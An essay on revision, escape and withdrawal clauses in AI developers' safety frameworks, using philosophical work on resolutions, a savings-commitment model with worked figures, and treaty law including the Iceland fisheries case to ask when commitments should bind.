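# Binding force versus flexibility: revision clauses and escape hatches in safety commitments

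## What are revision clauses and escape hatches, and why do safety commitments have them?

A safety commitment is an organisation's public statement that it will take, or refrain from, certain actions to limit a danger. Organisations usually leave themselves a way to change course later. They may include a revision clause, which sets out who may change the text and by what steps, or an escape clause, which suspends an obligation in stated circumstances while the commitment stays in force. People loosely call both escape hatches. Treaties and constitutions have long contained them, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have written them into their safety policies.

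Suppose a developer promises not to train models beyond a certain level of capability until its security meets a certain standard. The level might be the ability to talk a novice through making a biological weapon, and the standard might be enough protection to keep a criminal gang from stealing the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Two years later, the next model is about to cross the level and the security work is unfinished. The developer announces that it has learned a great deal since it made the promise, that the standard no longer looks right, and that training will go ahead.

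The notice may be true. Engineers may have found that a competent thief can bypass the expensive measures the standard requires, or testers may have found that the model adds little to what a novice could get from a textbook. In that case the developer is engaged in honest updating, which means changing a commitment because new information shows that it no longer serves its purpose. But it may be that a rival is three months from release and the security work needs six. Then this is convenient abandonment, which means dropping a commitment because keeping it has become burdensome, whatever reasons the developer gives. An outsider can't tell from the notice which has happened, because a developer worried about a rival has every reason to give the same explanation as one that has learned something.

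### What developers promise

To judge whether a developer has broken a promise, people need to know which sentences in its policy documents are promises, since not all of them are. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". It groups plain present-tense statements, such as "we test every model before release", with the strongest commitments because policy documents ordinarily express standing duties that way.

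Most of these commitments appear in safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies on catastrophic risk. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Zhu describes the typical framework as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, committing the developer to test whether a model has crossed one, and specifying what happens if it has. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most work of this kind remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

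The promise in the example is an if-then commitment, meaning that stated safeguards must be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) why people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can support the same promise. Those who expect the capability soon expect the promise to produce real protections soon, while those who think it is decades off, or will never come, expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

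Such a promise gets its binding force from the pause commitment, a promise to stop or delay training or release when the required safeguards are not ready. Without one, a developer that reaches the threshold unprepared has missed a target but can still proceed with its model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that works on tests of AI models, compared the twelve existing policies. Nine contained conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. All twelve included provisions for updating the policy. Microsoft, for example, committed to pausing development and deployment if it met a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and acknowledged in the same document that advances in the science might "remove the need for existing requirements".

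That pairing need not be cynical, but a reader who wants to know how firmly a company has bound itself has to read the updating clause as well as the pause clause. Motives are also often mixed. When Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, it cited both competition and flaws it had found in its old rules, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### Four ways out

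The developer in the example wants to train its model before its security measures are finished. It has four ways to do so without simply breaking its commitment, and they have different lasting effects.

The developer can revise the text. Whoever the revision clause empowers, often the chief executive and the board, adopts a new version with a higher capability threshold or a lower security standard. This version replaces the old promise for this model and every later one, and the developer complies fully with it. Changing "will" to "aims to", or moving a decision from the board to a manager, can loosen an obligation as much as deleting a paragraph. If the developer does not list its changes, an outsider cannot tell adaptation from weakening, an observation Zhu repeats from an earlier assessment of the frameworks.

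A developer can invoke an escape clause by declaring that the circumstance it names has occurred. The text of the commitment stays the same. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the international law scholar Laurence Helfer describes the equivalent in treaties, where a state temporarily suspends some of its obligations, usually in response to something extraordinary, without leaving or violating the treaty. Karnofsky's sample clause for AI developers would let a company "cease adhering to these commitments" if an actor outside them came close to building more capable models. Nothing in the clause restores the obligation if the rival falls behind, so a company that used the wording as it stands could abandon its commitments permanently.

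A withdrawal clause lets a party leave a commitment altogether, usually after giving notice. Helfer reports that the notice period in treaties is most often six or twelve months. Withdrawal ends the tests, the thresholds and any reporting duties along with the obligation the party finds difficult. Of the four options, it is also the hardest to present as a routine change. A company that made its promise alone may not owe anyone notice unless the promise or a law requires it.

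A developer can also reinterpret a commitment without changing its words. If the promise says "train", the developer may decide that further work on an existing model is not training. If the standard mentions criminal gangs, the developer may decide that it doesn't cover a gang with help from an employee. Helfer calls this practice auto-interpretation and lists it with withholding funds and noncompliance among the informal ways states loosen their treaties. No clause authorises it, and because it leaves no new version or notice, people outside the company may never hear about it.

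These routes can substitute for one another. Treaty drafters have less need for narrow exceptions when withdrawal is easy. Restricting one route probably also increases the use of another, so if a company makes its text very hard to amend but leaves it vague, its lawyers have more reason to reinterpret it. Judging a revision clause alone misses these substitutions.

### Why leave a way out at all

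Almost all binding agreements between states include some form of flexibility. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) analyses a sample of international agreements, of which 70 percent have withdrawal provisions and 19 percent have escape clauses. Only thirteen agreements, around 6 percent, lack both and have no limit on their duration.

Helfer compares such provisions to insurance policies. A state that can leave an agreement that turns out badly is more willing to join and, once it has joined, to accept demanding terms. The same reasoning largely applies to companies. A developer that could never amend its security promise would be foolish to name a demanding standard for a model nobody has built yet, and its lawyers would steer it towards a promise that carried little risk for the company.

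AI developers have two further reasons to include such clauses. The first is uncertainty about which risks and safeguards matter. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that many of the tests and safeguards people were working on in 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that the risks then getting attention might not prove the important ones. The second is competition. If careful developers keep their promises and careless ones make none, the promises may do little except help the careless developers take the lead. Karnofsky offered the escape clause as a partial remedy for this problem, but conceded that voluntary promises would not in the long run stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

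### Yielding too soon and holding too long

A commitment can fail by yielding when it should hold. Suppose a developer persuades itself to drop its security standard and trains the model, and a gang then steals the weights. Dropping the standard does some damage even before the theft. Helfer notes that parties to a treaty invest less in complying when they expect their partners to withdraw. Similarly, a rival laboratory that sees one company drop its standard has less reason to pay for its own.

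A commitment can also fail by staying in force when it should change. The developer keeps following a standard that its own engineers know to be useless, or pauses while someone with worse security builds the same model. Jon Elster, a theorist of self-binding, quotes an old example from Spinoza in *Ulysses Unbound* (2009): the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet a king had no power to repeal an established law. Spinoza cites the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which King Darius signs a decree at his officials' urging, then discovers that they designed it to trap Daniel, a man he trusts. Darius spends the day looking for a way to save him, but the law stands and Daniel is thrown to the lions.

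Making a commitment harder to change can make it more likely to be broken. Helfer argues that when treaties are too hard to exit, states either don't agree to them at all or violate them widely when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. So a company that swears never to amend its policy may end up breaking it without following a procedure, giving reasons or setting a new standard.

The case for holding to a commitment is that nobody can take back stolen weights, whereas a company that waits six months for no good reason has mostly lost money. The counterargument is that a lost lead may be just as hard to recover, and that the public is no safer if a developer with weaker protections produces the model anyway. The strength of this counterargument depends on how close the rivals are and how much worse their security is, and the developer making it usually has the most to gain from overstating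 both. Policymakers face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

If a designer can adjust only how hard a commitment is to change, making it harder to abandon for convenience also makes it harder to correct. A board that refuses every request, for example, prevents both. To block changes made for convenience while allowing corrections, the board needs some way to take into account the reason for each request.

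### What Ulysses knew

The standard example of a commitment with no exit comes from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On her advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song and live. In Samuel Butler's 1900 translation, he tells them to bind him "more tightly still" if he begs to be freed. When he does beg, by frowning because they cannot hear him, two of the men add more rope. The crew untie him when the ship is out of range of the song.

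Krzysztof Pelc, who studies international trade rules, asks his graduate students how the shipmates in this scene know which Ulysses to trust (Pelc 2026, in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*). In the poem, Circe has named the danger, foretold that Ulysses will plead, and tied the danger to a place, so the crew know when to hold him and when to let him go. They also have wax in their ears, so the song cannot affect their judgement. The directors and employees of an AI company, many of whom own shares in it, have no such protection.

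Circe advises Ulysses to have himself tied up only for the Sirens, where she knows beforehand what he ought to do. Beyond them the ship can take either of two routes, and in Homer's telling she declines to say in full which is right. She describes both and tells him to think it over himself.

Later in the same book Ulysses tries a commitment without that knowledge. The crew insist on landing for a night on the island where the sun god keeps his cattle, and Ulysses makes them swear not to kill any of them. Then the wind turns and holds them there for a month. They keep the oath while the food lasts. When it runs out, Eurylochus, who tightened the ropes earlier, argues that starvation is the worst of all deaths and that they should eat the cattle now and build the god a temple when they get home. They eat, and Zeus wrecks the ship and drowns everyone except Ulysses. The men knew the danger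 because Ulysses had passed on the warning, but no one knew how long they would have to hold out, and the oath made no provision for a month of contrary wind. It is hard to tell whether Eurylochus was updating honestly. The wind and the empty stores were real news, but he was also very hungry and would have given much the same speech if hunger had been his only reason.

A developer's promise about models that do not exist yet is closer to that oath than to the ropes. No one can know in advance which capability will prove dangerous, which safeguard will be enough, or when the danger will have passed, so the developer needs a way out. This raises the problem that runs through Pelc's *Making and bending international rules*, which is how to allow the flexibility that rules need while preventing its abuse. For safety commitments, the question is which procedures allow honest updates but block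 abandonment for convenience. A procedure's pass ratio, the rate at which it approves honest updates divided by the rate at which it approves convenient abandonment, roughly measures how well it does this. A board that approves everything has a pass ratio of one, so an outsider cannot learn from its approval whether a request was honest. A board that approves eight in ten honest requests and two in ten convenient ones has a pass ratio of four.

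## When should a commitment override its author's later judgement?

A board can't treat the sincerity of people who ask to relax a commitment as evidence that the request is justified. People under temptation often come to believe the argument that suits them, so executives who want a lower security standard may feel just as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in a single person, such as a smoker who resolved last week to quit, now judges that one more cigarette would be fine, and has to choose whether to follow that judgement or his earlier resolution.

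### Resolutions and judgement shift

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to overcome contrary inclinations that its author expects to have. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and goes to another on a whim is at worst fickle, but someone who resolves to work this evening because he expects temptation, and then goes out, is weak-willed. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as being too ready to abandon resolutions, whereas the traditional view defined it as acting against one's own judgement. A man who believes he ought to give up meat but admits he never will is acting against his judgement without abandoning a resolution. Similarly, a developer that thinks better security would be right but never promises it may deserve criticism, though not for weakness of will.

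Temptation affects judgement as well as desire. Holton uses the term "judgement shift" for a change, caused by temptation, in what someone believes is right, and Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* quotes his claim that "temptation normally induces judgment shift". A smoker who lights up has usually first concluded that no single cigarette will do him much harm, which is true, and that he can quit just as well after this one, which may be true. The same argument applies equally well to the next cigarette, so a smoker who accepts it each time never quits. An AI developer can reason the same way about its models, since finishing the security work late for one model may add little risk, and the same may be true of the next model.

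Holton thinks people should drop some resolutions. He imagines resolving to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and finding after one day that he desperately wants water. Carrying on would be stubborn, because his reason for the resolution was trivial and the desire is far stronger than he foresaw. He also thinks it isn't weak-willed to drop a resolution after becoming convinced, even on poor grounds, that it rested on a false premise, unless that conviction is a rationalisation triggered by the desire the resolution was meant to defeat.

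These cases suggest that anyone who wants to revise a safety commitment should ask whether the thing that changed is one of the pressures the commitment was meant to withstand. A developer that promises a security standard knows that rivals will press it, so a rival three months from release is not a reason to revise the standard, but the discovery that a competent thief can bypass the required measures is. The question won't always settle the matter. The developer can reply, like the thirsty man, that the pressure turned out far stronger than anyone foresaw, and sometimes that will be correct. A developer with a motive to revise can also search its old policy for false premises, and a policy written two years earlier will usually contain a few.

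### Can a past decision give a reason?

The main objection to keeping a resolution against one's present judgement is that deciding to do something doesn't make it right. If smoking now looks best to a smoker, all things considered, his earlier decision not to smoke doesn't change what smoking does to him. And if decisions could create reasons from nothing, people could make any foolish act reasonable by first resolving to do it. Hinchman (2017) asks why the perspective of the self who acts shouldn't settle what is rational for that self. A company's current directors likewise have the current facts, and a document their predecessors wrote can't make a useless safeguard worth having.

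Holton replies that a resolute person need not act against his present judgement, because he need not form one. According to the summary of *Rational Resolve* (2004) in Holton's *Bibliography*, it can be rational to leave closed both the question of what to do and the question of what would be best. The smoker who refuses to reopen the matter would change his mind if he thought about it, but because he hasn't, he has no new judgement to act against.

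*Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, supports this with an example that involves no temptation. An officer defending a ship learns that an attack is coming from somewhere in a thirty-degree arc to the north-east. With time he could calculate the attacker's exact position, but he expects further attacks that will need his attention, so he doesn't wait. He knows he would revise his plan if he went back and did the calculation, but he is still right not to go back, because the time has better uses. Knowing that you would change your mind if you reconsidered therefore doesn't prove that you should reconsider.

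An organisation can copy this to some extent by controlling its agenda. If a board reviews its security standard only at a fixed annual meeting, nobody can talk it into a change in the week before a launch. The drawback is that important new information will sometimes arrive that week, and the board won't be able to act on it until the next review.

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention Holton builds on, defends a more limited version. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he emphasises cases where someone sticks to a plan out of habit, without deliberating, and argues that we should then judge the habit by its consequences rather than judging each act separately. He restricts the argument to these cases to avoid the charge of "rule-worship", which J. J. C. Smart made against some moral theories. Rule-worship means following a generally useful rule even when one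 can see that breaking it would do more good. A board that has already heard the evidence is open to this charge, because once its members know that a safeguard is useless, they can't appeal to the advantages of not having examined the question.

Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and a second to keep to the first despite temptation. Liberman objects that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. A company has this problem if it adopts a rule against its executives amending a policy but leaves them free to amend the rule.

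*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) argues that a past decision can still count after someone has reconsidered it. The smoker who now thinks he should smoke disagrees with his own past judgement, and should take that disagreement into account. It is often reasonable to lose some confidence when a well-informed person disagrees with you, and last week's smoker was well informed about this smoker's life. On this view the past decision is evidence about what is best, which answers the complaint that it creates a reason from nothing. Its weight depends on whether he was better placed to judge then or now. He had no cigarette in front of him last week, but he may have learned something since. Likewise, the directors who wrote a security standard had no launch at stake, but they lacked whatever the engineers have found out since then.

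Bales and Handfield (2021) go further and hold that resolutions themselves provide reasons, so a tempted person who consults only his other beliefs and desires overlooks a reason. A similar conclusion is easier to reach for a public commitment, because other people rely on it. A laboratory that spent money on security because a rival promised to do the same has grounds for complaint if the rival backs out, even if the rival's directors are right that the standard was too high.

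### Judging from the end

Bratman also tries to settle the dispute between the earlier and the later self by appealing to a third point in time, the end of the plan. Another set of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describes the two views he wants to replace. Sophistication treats a person's ranking of the options at the moment of action as decisive, which means that he gives in to temptation. Strong resolution treats his ranking when he made the resolution as decisive, which makes him resemble a machine locked into a plan. Bratman adds a no-regret condition, which requires that at the plan's end the person would be glad if he had stuck with the resolution and would regret it if he had not.

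Michael Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, which develops the no-regret condition, takes part of its title from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make him ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so by the time for drinking he has either won it or not. Someone who drank would later wish he hadn't, so the no-regret condition doesn't support drinking. Some safety commitments resemble this case. A company might promise to pause in order to head off a regulation, and the company's directors could abandon the promise without regret once the legislature had dropped the bill. The legislators would still have a grievance, so a test based on the author's own regrets covers only part of what a public promise involves.

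Rare disasters cause more trouble for the condition. Suppose that skipping a safeguard gives thieves a one-in-a-hundred chance of stealing a model. Of a hundred developers that skip it, about ninety-nine will later be glad of the time they saved, and most will have learned nothing from their luck. For safety commitments, it would be better to ask what the directors would later think of the decision if they didn't know how it turned out.

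### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who lets his wife decide whether he can reverse a commitment. He will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

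Parfit thinks that a promise of this kind is normally easy to get out of. Most people believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to him, whatever the promise says. Parfit compares such a promise to a general's order to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order. If the general then tells his troops to disregard that order and retreat, they should retreat. The exceptions involve clouded judgement, as with an addict begging for cigarettes or Odysseus at the mast, but the middle-aged Russian's judgement need not be clouded. If his wife shares the common view of promises and still believes he can't release her, Parfit says, she must think she made her promise to someone else, the young man, who in a sense no longer exists.

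Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies this idea selectively. If the older man is too different from the younger one to release the wife, then the younger one had no right to sign away the older one's land, since by Parfit's principle a promise can bind only the self who makes it. The wife has also aged about twenty years and may no longer be the self who promised. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories and character traits, and with them some of his right to release her.

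Companies could easily exploit talk of successive selves. A new chief executive may describe an old safety pledge as the previous management's, although the company has kept its name, its contracts and the goodwill it gained from the pledge. Parfit anticipates this kind of excuse. He imagines a man who says that it was only his past self who robbed the bank this morning, and notes that other people could more plausibly reply that it was him.

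Whatever theory of selves we accept, the Russian's arrangement has a practical merit because it leaves the decision to someone who may not share his change of heart. His mistake is asking his wife to refuse every request, which makes the revision clause unusable. If he learned that the gift would pass straight to the peasants' creditors and that a different deed would avoid this, her promise would still oblige her to refuse the change. If he had asked her to consent to changes that helped the peasants and refuse those that helped only him, she could sometimes have told honest updating from convenient abandonment. Even then she would not be an ideal judge, since she would presumably live on the estates too.

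### Rules that ignore arguments

A flat refusal does protect the young Russian against one danger, his later self's skill in argument. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, discussed this danger in his 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*. He uses the phrase for how hard it is to abuse a style of reasoning to justify something one had already decided for other reasons. A style with little resistance is worthless as a guide, he argues, because "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". He recommends holding principles that override slick reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort one's reasoning. He therefore advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up frontier, fully autonomous AI.

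A developer may argue that it must go ahead because someone less careful will build the model otherwise. That argument supports training the model with all of the promised security, half of it or none, and it will be just as persuasive next year. Suppose instead that the developer has promised not to train beyond a certain level until a hired team has tried and failed to steal the weights. Someone who wants to proceed then has much less room to argue, because the team has either failed or it hasn't.

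A firm rule protects against clever arguments by excluding all arguments, including good ones. No argument could change Persian law, so King Darius could not save Daniel. A company can also still reinterpret a firm rule's wording. Buterin's second defence, having no stake in the answer, partly avoids both problems. People without a stake have less reason to produce slick arguments and can still listen to sound ones, but few people inside an AI company are in that position.

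### How selective must a procedure be?

How rigid a commitment should be depends on how often the wish to revise it is mistaken, and on how much harm is done by revising it wrongly or by wrongly leaving it unchanged. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

Let p be the chance that a developer's wish to revise its commitment is well founded. A good revision brings a gain of G compared with leaving the commitment alone, and a bad one brings a loss of L. Under a rigid commitment nothing changes, so the result is zero. Under free revision every wish goes through, and the expected result is pG − (1 − p)L. That is better than zero only if

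p > L / (L + G).

If L is 9 and G is 1, the threshold is 0.9, so free revision is better than rigidity only when more than 90% of wishes to revise are well founded.

Now add a procedure that passes good revisions at rate s and bad ones at rate f. The expected result becomes spG − f(1 − p)L, which beats rigidity only if

s / f > (1 − p)L / (pG).

The left-hand side is the pass ratio. With p at one half and the same values of L and G, it has to exceed 9. A board that approves eight in ten honest requests and two in ten convenient ones has a pass ratio of only 4. Out of a hundred requests, fifty of each kind, it approves forty honest ones, which gain 40, and ten convenient ones, which lose 90. The net loss of 50 is far smaller than the loss of 400 under free revision, but the developer would have done better with no revision clause at all. A stricter board that approved half of the honest requests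 and one in twenty of the convenient ones would have a pass ratio of 10 and a net gain of 2.5, even though it rejected twenty-five honest requests.

Approval also works as evidence. Of the fifty revisions that the first board approves, forty are good, so its approval raises the chance that a revision is good from 50 to 80 percent. It needed to raise it above 90 percent, the same threshold that free revision had to meet. The pass ratio a procedure must exceed varies widely with the inputs:

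| Chance that the wish is well founded | Loss equals gain | Loss is 3 times gain | Loss is 9 times gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Where the figure is below 1, even unrestricted revision is better than allowing none. So two people can agree on everything about the procedure and still disagree about a revision clause. Someone who fears that a careless rival will take the lead sets G high, because refusing a revision would then forgo a great deal, and will accept a lenient board. Someone who fears the theft of a dangerous model sets L high and wants a board that almost never approves a revision.

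The calculation leaves out the time and effort of running the procedure, and it treats p as fixed. An easy procedure probably attracts more requests made for convenience, while a strict one discourages weak cases. A developer whose judgement has shifted will sincerely estimate p, the chance that it is right, at 0.95, and so will pass a threshold of 0.9 every time it is tempted. It would do better to let someone else estimate p, or to check how its earlier wishes to revise looked a year later.

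### A fixed minimum with free choice above it

Revisions often vary in degree, and a rule can limit their size so that nobody has to judge the author's reasons. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) derives the best such rule for a person who is saving money.

The person has a sum y to divide between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Before he spends anything, he learns his present need, θ. A high θ, after an illness for example, makes money more valuable to him now. Before he learns θ, he wants to maximise the expected value of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure what he gets from spending now and later. When he chooses how much to spend, he maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β means he gives the future less weight, so 1 − β measures his temptation. His earlier and later selves agree about how great the need is and disagree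 only about how much the future should count.

The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that only the person observes θ. If an outsider could verify it, the person could sign a contract that allowed him exactly the right amount for each level of need, and temptation would do no harm. The second is that he can protect himself only by removing options in advance, for instance by putting money into an account he can't touch until later. The rule can't compensate him when his need is high or charge him for claiming that it is.

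Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, provided that genuine need has an upper limit. This is because a tempted person with need θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with the greater need θ/β. Suppose that needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. Someone with a need of 1.1 wants to spend like an untempted person with a need of 1.375, a need that some people do have, so the choice could be justified. Someone with a need of 1.3 wants to spend as if the need were 1.625, which is greater than anyone's. Tempted people with needs above 1.2 would therefore all choose to spend more than even the neediest untempted person would, and a rule that lets them spend more as their need rises does no good.

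The best cut-off is somewhat lower, because it is worth restraining some people who could have made a case. If every need between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely, the cut-off is 1.0 under the formula that Amador and colleagues derive. With 100 to divide, and logarithms for U and W (a common choice in economics), the rule is to save at least 44.4. Anyone with a need below 1.0 chooses freely and saves more than 44.4. Everyone else saves exactly 44.4, which is right on average because an untempted person with their average need of 1.25 would save that amount. The person with the greatest need, 1.5, should ideally save 40. The rule makes him save 4.4 too much, but without it he would save 5.2 too little.

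Amador and colleagues prove in general that stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum. In this example, the minimum rises to 48.3 if β falls to 0.6, and if β falls to 0.5, everyone has to save exactly 50.

A minimum with free choice above it is the best rule only if the likelihood of different needs also does not fall too steeply as need rises. If f is the density of needs θ and f′ is its slope, θf′/f must stay at or above −(2 − β)/(1 − β) for needs up to roughly the cut-off. Many common distributions satisfy this condition, and nearly all do when temptation is weak. Where it fails, a more complicated rule does better. That rule might also forbid a band of middling amounts, which pushes the people inside the band to one edge or the other and helps if enough of them end up saving more. Sometimes the best rule includes an option that wastes part of the money, much like the models in which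 escape has a price.

### A floor of safeguards

The same reasoning applies to AI, with safeguards in place of saving and a faster launch in place of spending now. A developer knows things that outsiders don't, such as how well a measure really works, and it is inclined to hurry. That inclination need not come from irrationality or self-deception. Amador and colleagues point out that their results depend on a disagreement between whoever sets the rule and whoever acts under it, whatever its source. They apply the same mathematics to a government that likes public spending more than its citizens do, and to people who ignore how their choices benefit their neighbours. A developer that would bear only part of the harm from a stolen model resembles the people in the second case.

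The model therefore supports a safety framework in two parts. The first is a minimum set of safeguards that the developer keeps whatever its reasons for wanting less, and that the revision clause can't change. Above that minimum, the developer adjusts its practice as it sees fit. The minimum is most useful where a procedure's pass ratio would be close to one, because it limits how much anyone can request without requiring a judgement about whether a particular request is honest.

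A close rival increases a developer's temptation to cut corners, and in the model greater temptation is a reason to raise the minimum. Karnofsky's sample escape clause instead releases a developer when a rival comes close. The clause could still be right where a close rival creates a genuine need to hurry, and most races probably involve both need and temptation.

The analogy is weakest on the value of safeguards. In the model, an extra unit of saving is always worth something later, and everyone knows how much. But a safeguard may turn out to be worthless, and a floor that requires particular measures would then oblige the developer to keep maintaining useless safeguards. A floor that requires a result, such as that a skilled team has tried and failed to steal the weights, should stay useful for longer than one that requires particular equipment, but it leaves more room to argue about whether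 the team was skilled enough.

The floor is also much harder to set for AI than for savings. The saver knows the range of his possible needs and how likely each one is, and nobody has such figures for AI. People disagree even about whether the needs have an upper limit. Amador and colleagues note that if needs have no limit and extreme ones are common enough, complete freedom can be the best rule. People who think losing a race to a reckless rival would be catastrophic are in effect claiming that AI meets those conditions, and anyone who accepts that claim can't cite the theorem in favour of a floor.

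The original model covers a single decision, and Amador and colleagues extend it to several periods only when the need in each period is independent of the need in the one before. Halac and Yared study a government whose circumstances persist from one period to the next. That is closer to an AI developer's position, since a rival that is close this month will probably be close next month. A model of one saver also can't capture how competitors affect one another. If several developers kept the same floor, each would have less to fear from the others and so less reason to want an exception.

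A developer's reasons are easier to check than the saver's, because outsiders can verify some of the relevant facts by running their own tests on a model or by trying to break into the building. To the extent that they can, a procedure that checks reasons will work better than a fixed minimum that ignores them. But the saver's money is out of his reach, while a company's board can amend its own minimum at the next meeting. The minimum therefore binds only if someone outside the company, such as a regulator, has to agree to the change.

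## When does treaty law let a state out because circumstances have changed?

Unlike a company with its own safety policy, a state that signs a treaty usually has to persuade others before it can change its commitments. The other parties can object, and sometimes a court decides who is right. Lawyers have therefore had to work out which changes in circumstances should end a commitment and which only make it unwelcome.

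The basic rule of treaty law is that treaties must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*). Every treaty in force binds the states that are party to it, and they must perform it in good faith. The exception is *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), the doctrine that states agree to a treaty on the assumption that certain circumstances will last, and that the treaty may lapse if they don't. A broad reading of this exception would cancel the rule, because something always changes between the day a state signs and the day it wants to leave. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers how states make, interpret and end treaties, kept the exception but made it narrow.

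### The conditions in Article 62

Under Article 62 of the Convention, a state may rely on changed circumstances to leave a treaty only if it meets four conditions. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The change must also radically transform the extent of the remaining obligations.

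Suppose two countries fear a third, and one agrees to host the other's naval base for fifty years. Ten years later the third country breaks up and threatens nobody. That is a fundamental change, and perhaps neither government foresaw it. The threat was also the reason both signed, and a motive that only one side had would not be a basis of the parties' consent. The host's plea to be released would probably still fail, because it has lost its reason for the promise but still owes the same harbour to the same ships. Its case would be better if the tenant started a war and launched attacks from the base, since providing a harbour would then expose the host to retaliation.

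Article 62 is therefore stricter than a test of whether a state has honestly revised its view. The host has learned that its commitment no longer serves its purpose, but it still can't leave. This makes sense because the tenant gave something in return, perhaps protection or money, and has built piers.

Under Article 62, a state cannot use changed circumstances to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary. It also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of another obligation it owed the other parties. Without this second exclusion, a government could stop paying for a joint project, wait for it to fail and then cite the failure as grounds for leaving the treaty.

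A state that meets the conditions must also notify the other parties, under Article 65, of what it proposes to do and why, and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If a party objects, the two sides must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation, arbitration or a court. If they reach no settlement within twelve months, either can take the dispute to conciliation under Article 66, though conciliators can only recommend an outcome.

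### Iceland and the right to be sued

The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973) arose from a dispute over cod fishing. In 1958 Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 12 nautical miles, and Britain sent the Royal Navy to oppose it. In a 1961 settlement, Britain accepted the 12-mile zone, with a three-year transition for its boats. Iceland's parliament had already resolved to seek rights over the whole continental shelf, so Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either side refer a dispute about it to the Court.

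Britain first asked Iceland not to apply any new limit to British ships until the Court had ruled. Iceland's foreign minister called this the most difficult part of the problem, and the next day the two sides began discussing six months' notice instead. The Court later assumed that the negotiators chose this period because they thought it long enough to negotiate or, failing that, to put the matter before judges who could order temporary measures.

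In August 1971 Iceland gave notice that it would extend its fishing zone again, and it later set the new limit at 50 miles. Britain sued. Iceland declined to appear, but argued in letters and public statements that the 1961 agreement had lapsed. It said that the law had changed. Twelve-mile zones were now common and Britain claimed one itself, so Iceland had made concessions for something it would soon have had without them. It also said that modern fleets could catch far more fish, which endangered the stocks the country depended on.

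The Court held by fourteen votes to one that it could hear the case. The judges accepted that Iceland's original motive for the agreement might well have disappeared, but the agreement also provided a way of settling later claims, and that purpose hadn't changed. Iceland had already enjoyed its side of the bargain for a decade. The judges didn't decide how dangerous the fleets had become, because the only obligation in question was the duty to let the Court decide. A change must turn performance into "something essentially different from that originally undertaken", and going to court over a new fishing limit was exactly what Iceland had undertaken to do. The state of the fish stocks might help Iceland win the case, but it didn't release Iceland from the Court's jurisdiction.

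Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge, agreed with the result in a separate opinion. He wrote that a man is naturally annoyed to find that prices have fallen since he bought something, but can't ask for his money back on that ground. He also pointed out that Iceland's extension was not an unforeseen change, because the parties had specified it in 1961 as the event that would trigger the clause. Holton's account of resolutions suggested a similar question, whether the change is one of the pressures the commitment was meant to withstand. Fitzmaurice quoted an earlier ruling that if a mere allegation that a treaty had ended could defeat its clause on disputes, all such clauses could become a dead letter. A company could defeat a revision clause in the same way, by announcing that the policy containing it no longer applied.

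The one dissenter, Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico, was less sure that Iceland had agreed freely. Iceland had hinted that it signed under pressure from the navy, which the majority dismissed as a vague charge without evidence. Padilla Nervo replied that a great power can put pressure on a small one without leaving any documents as evidence.

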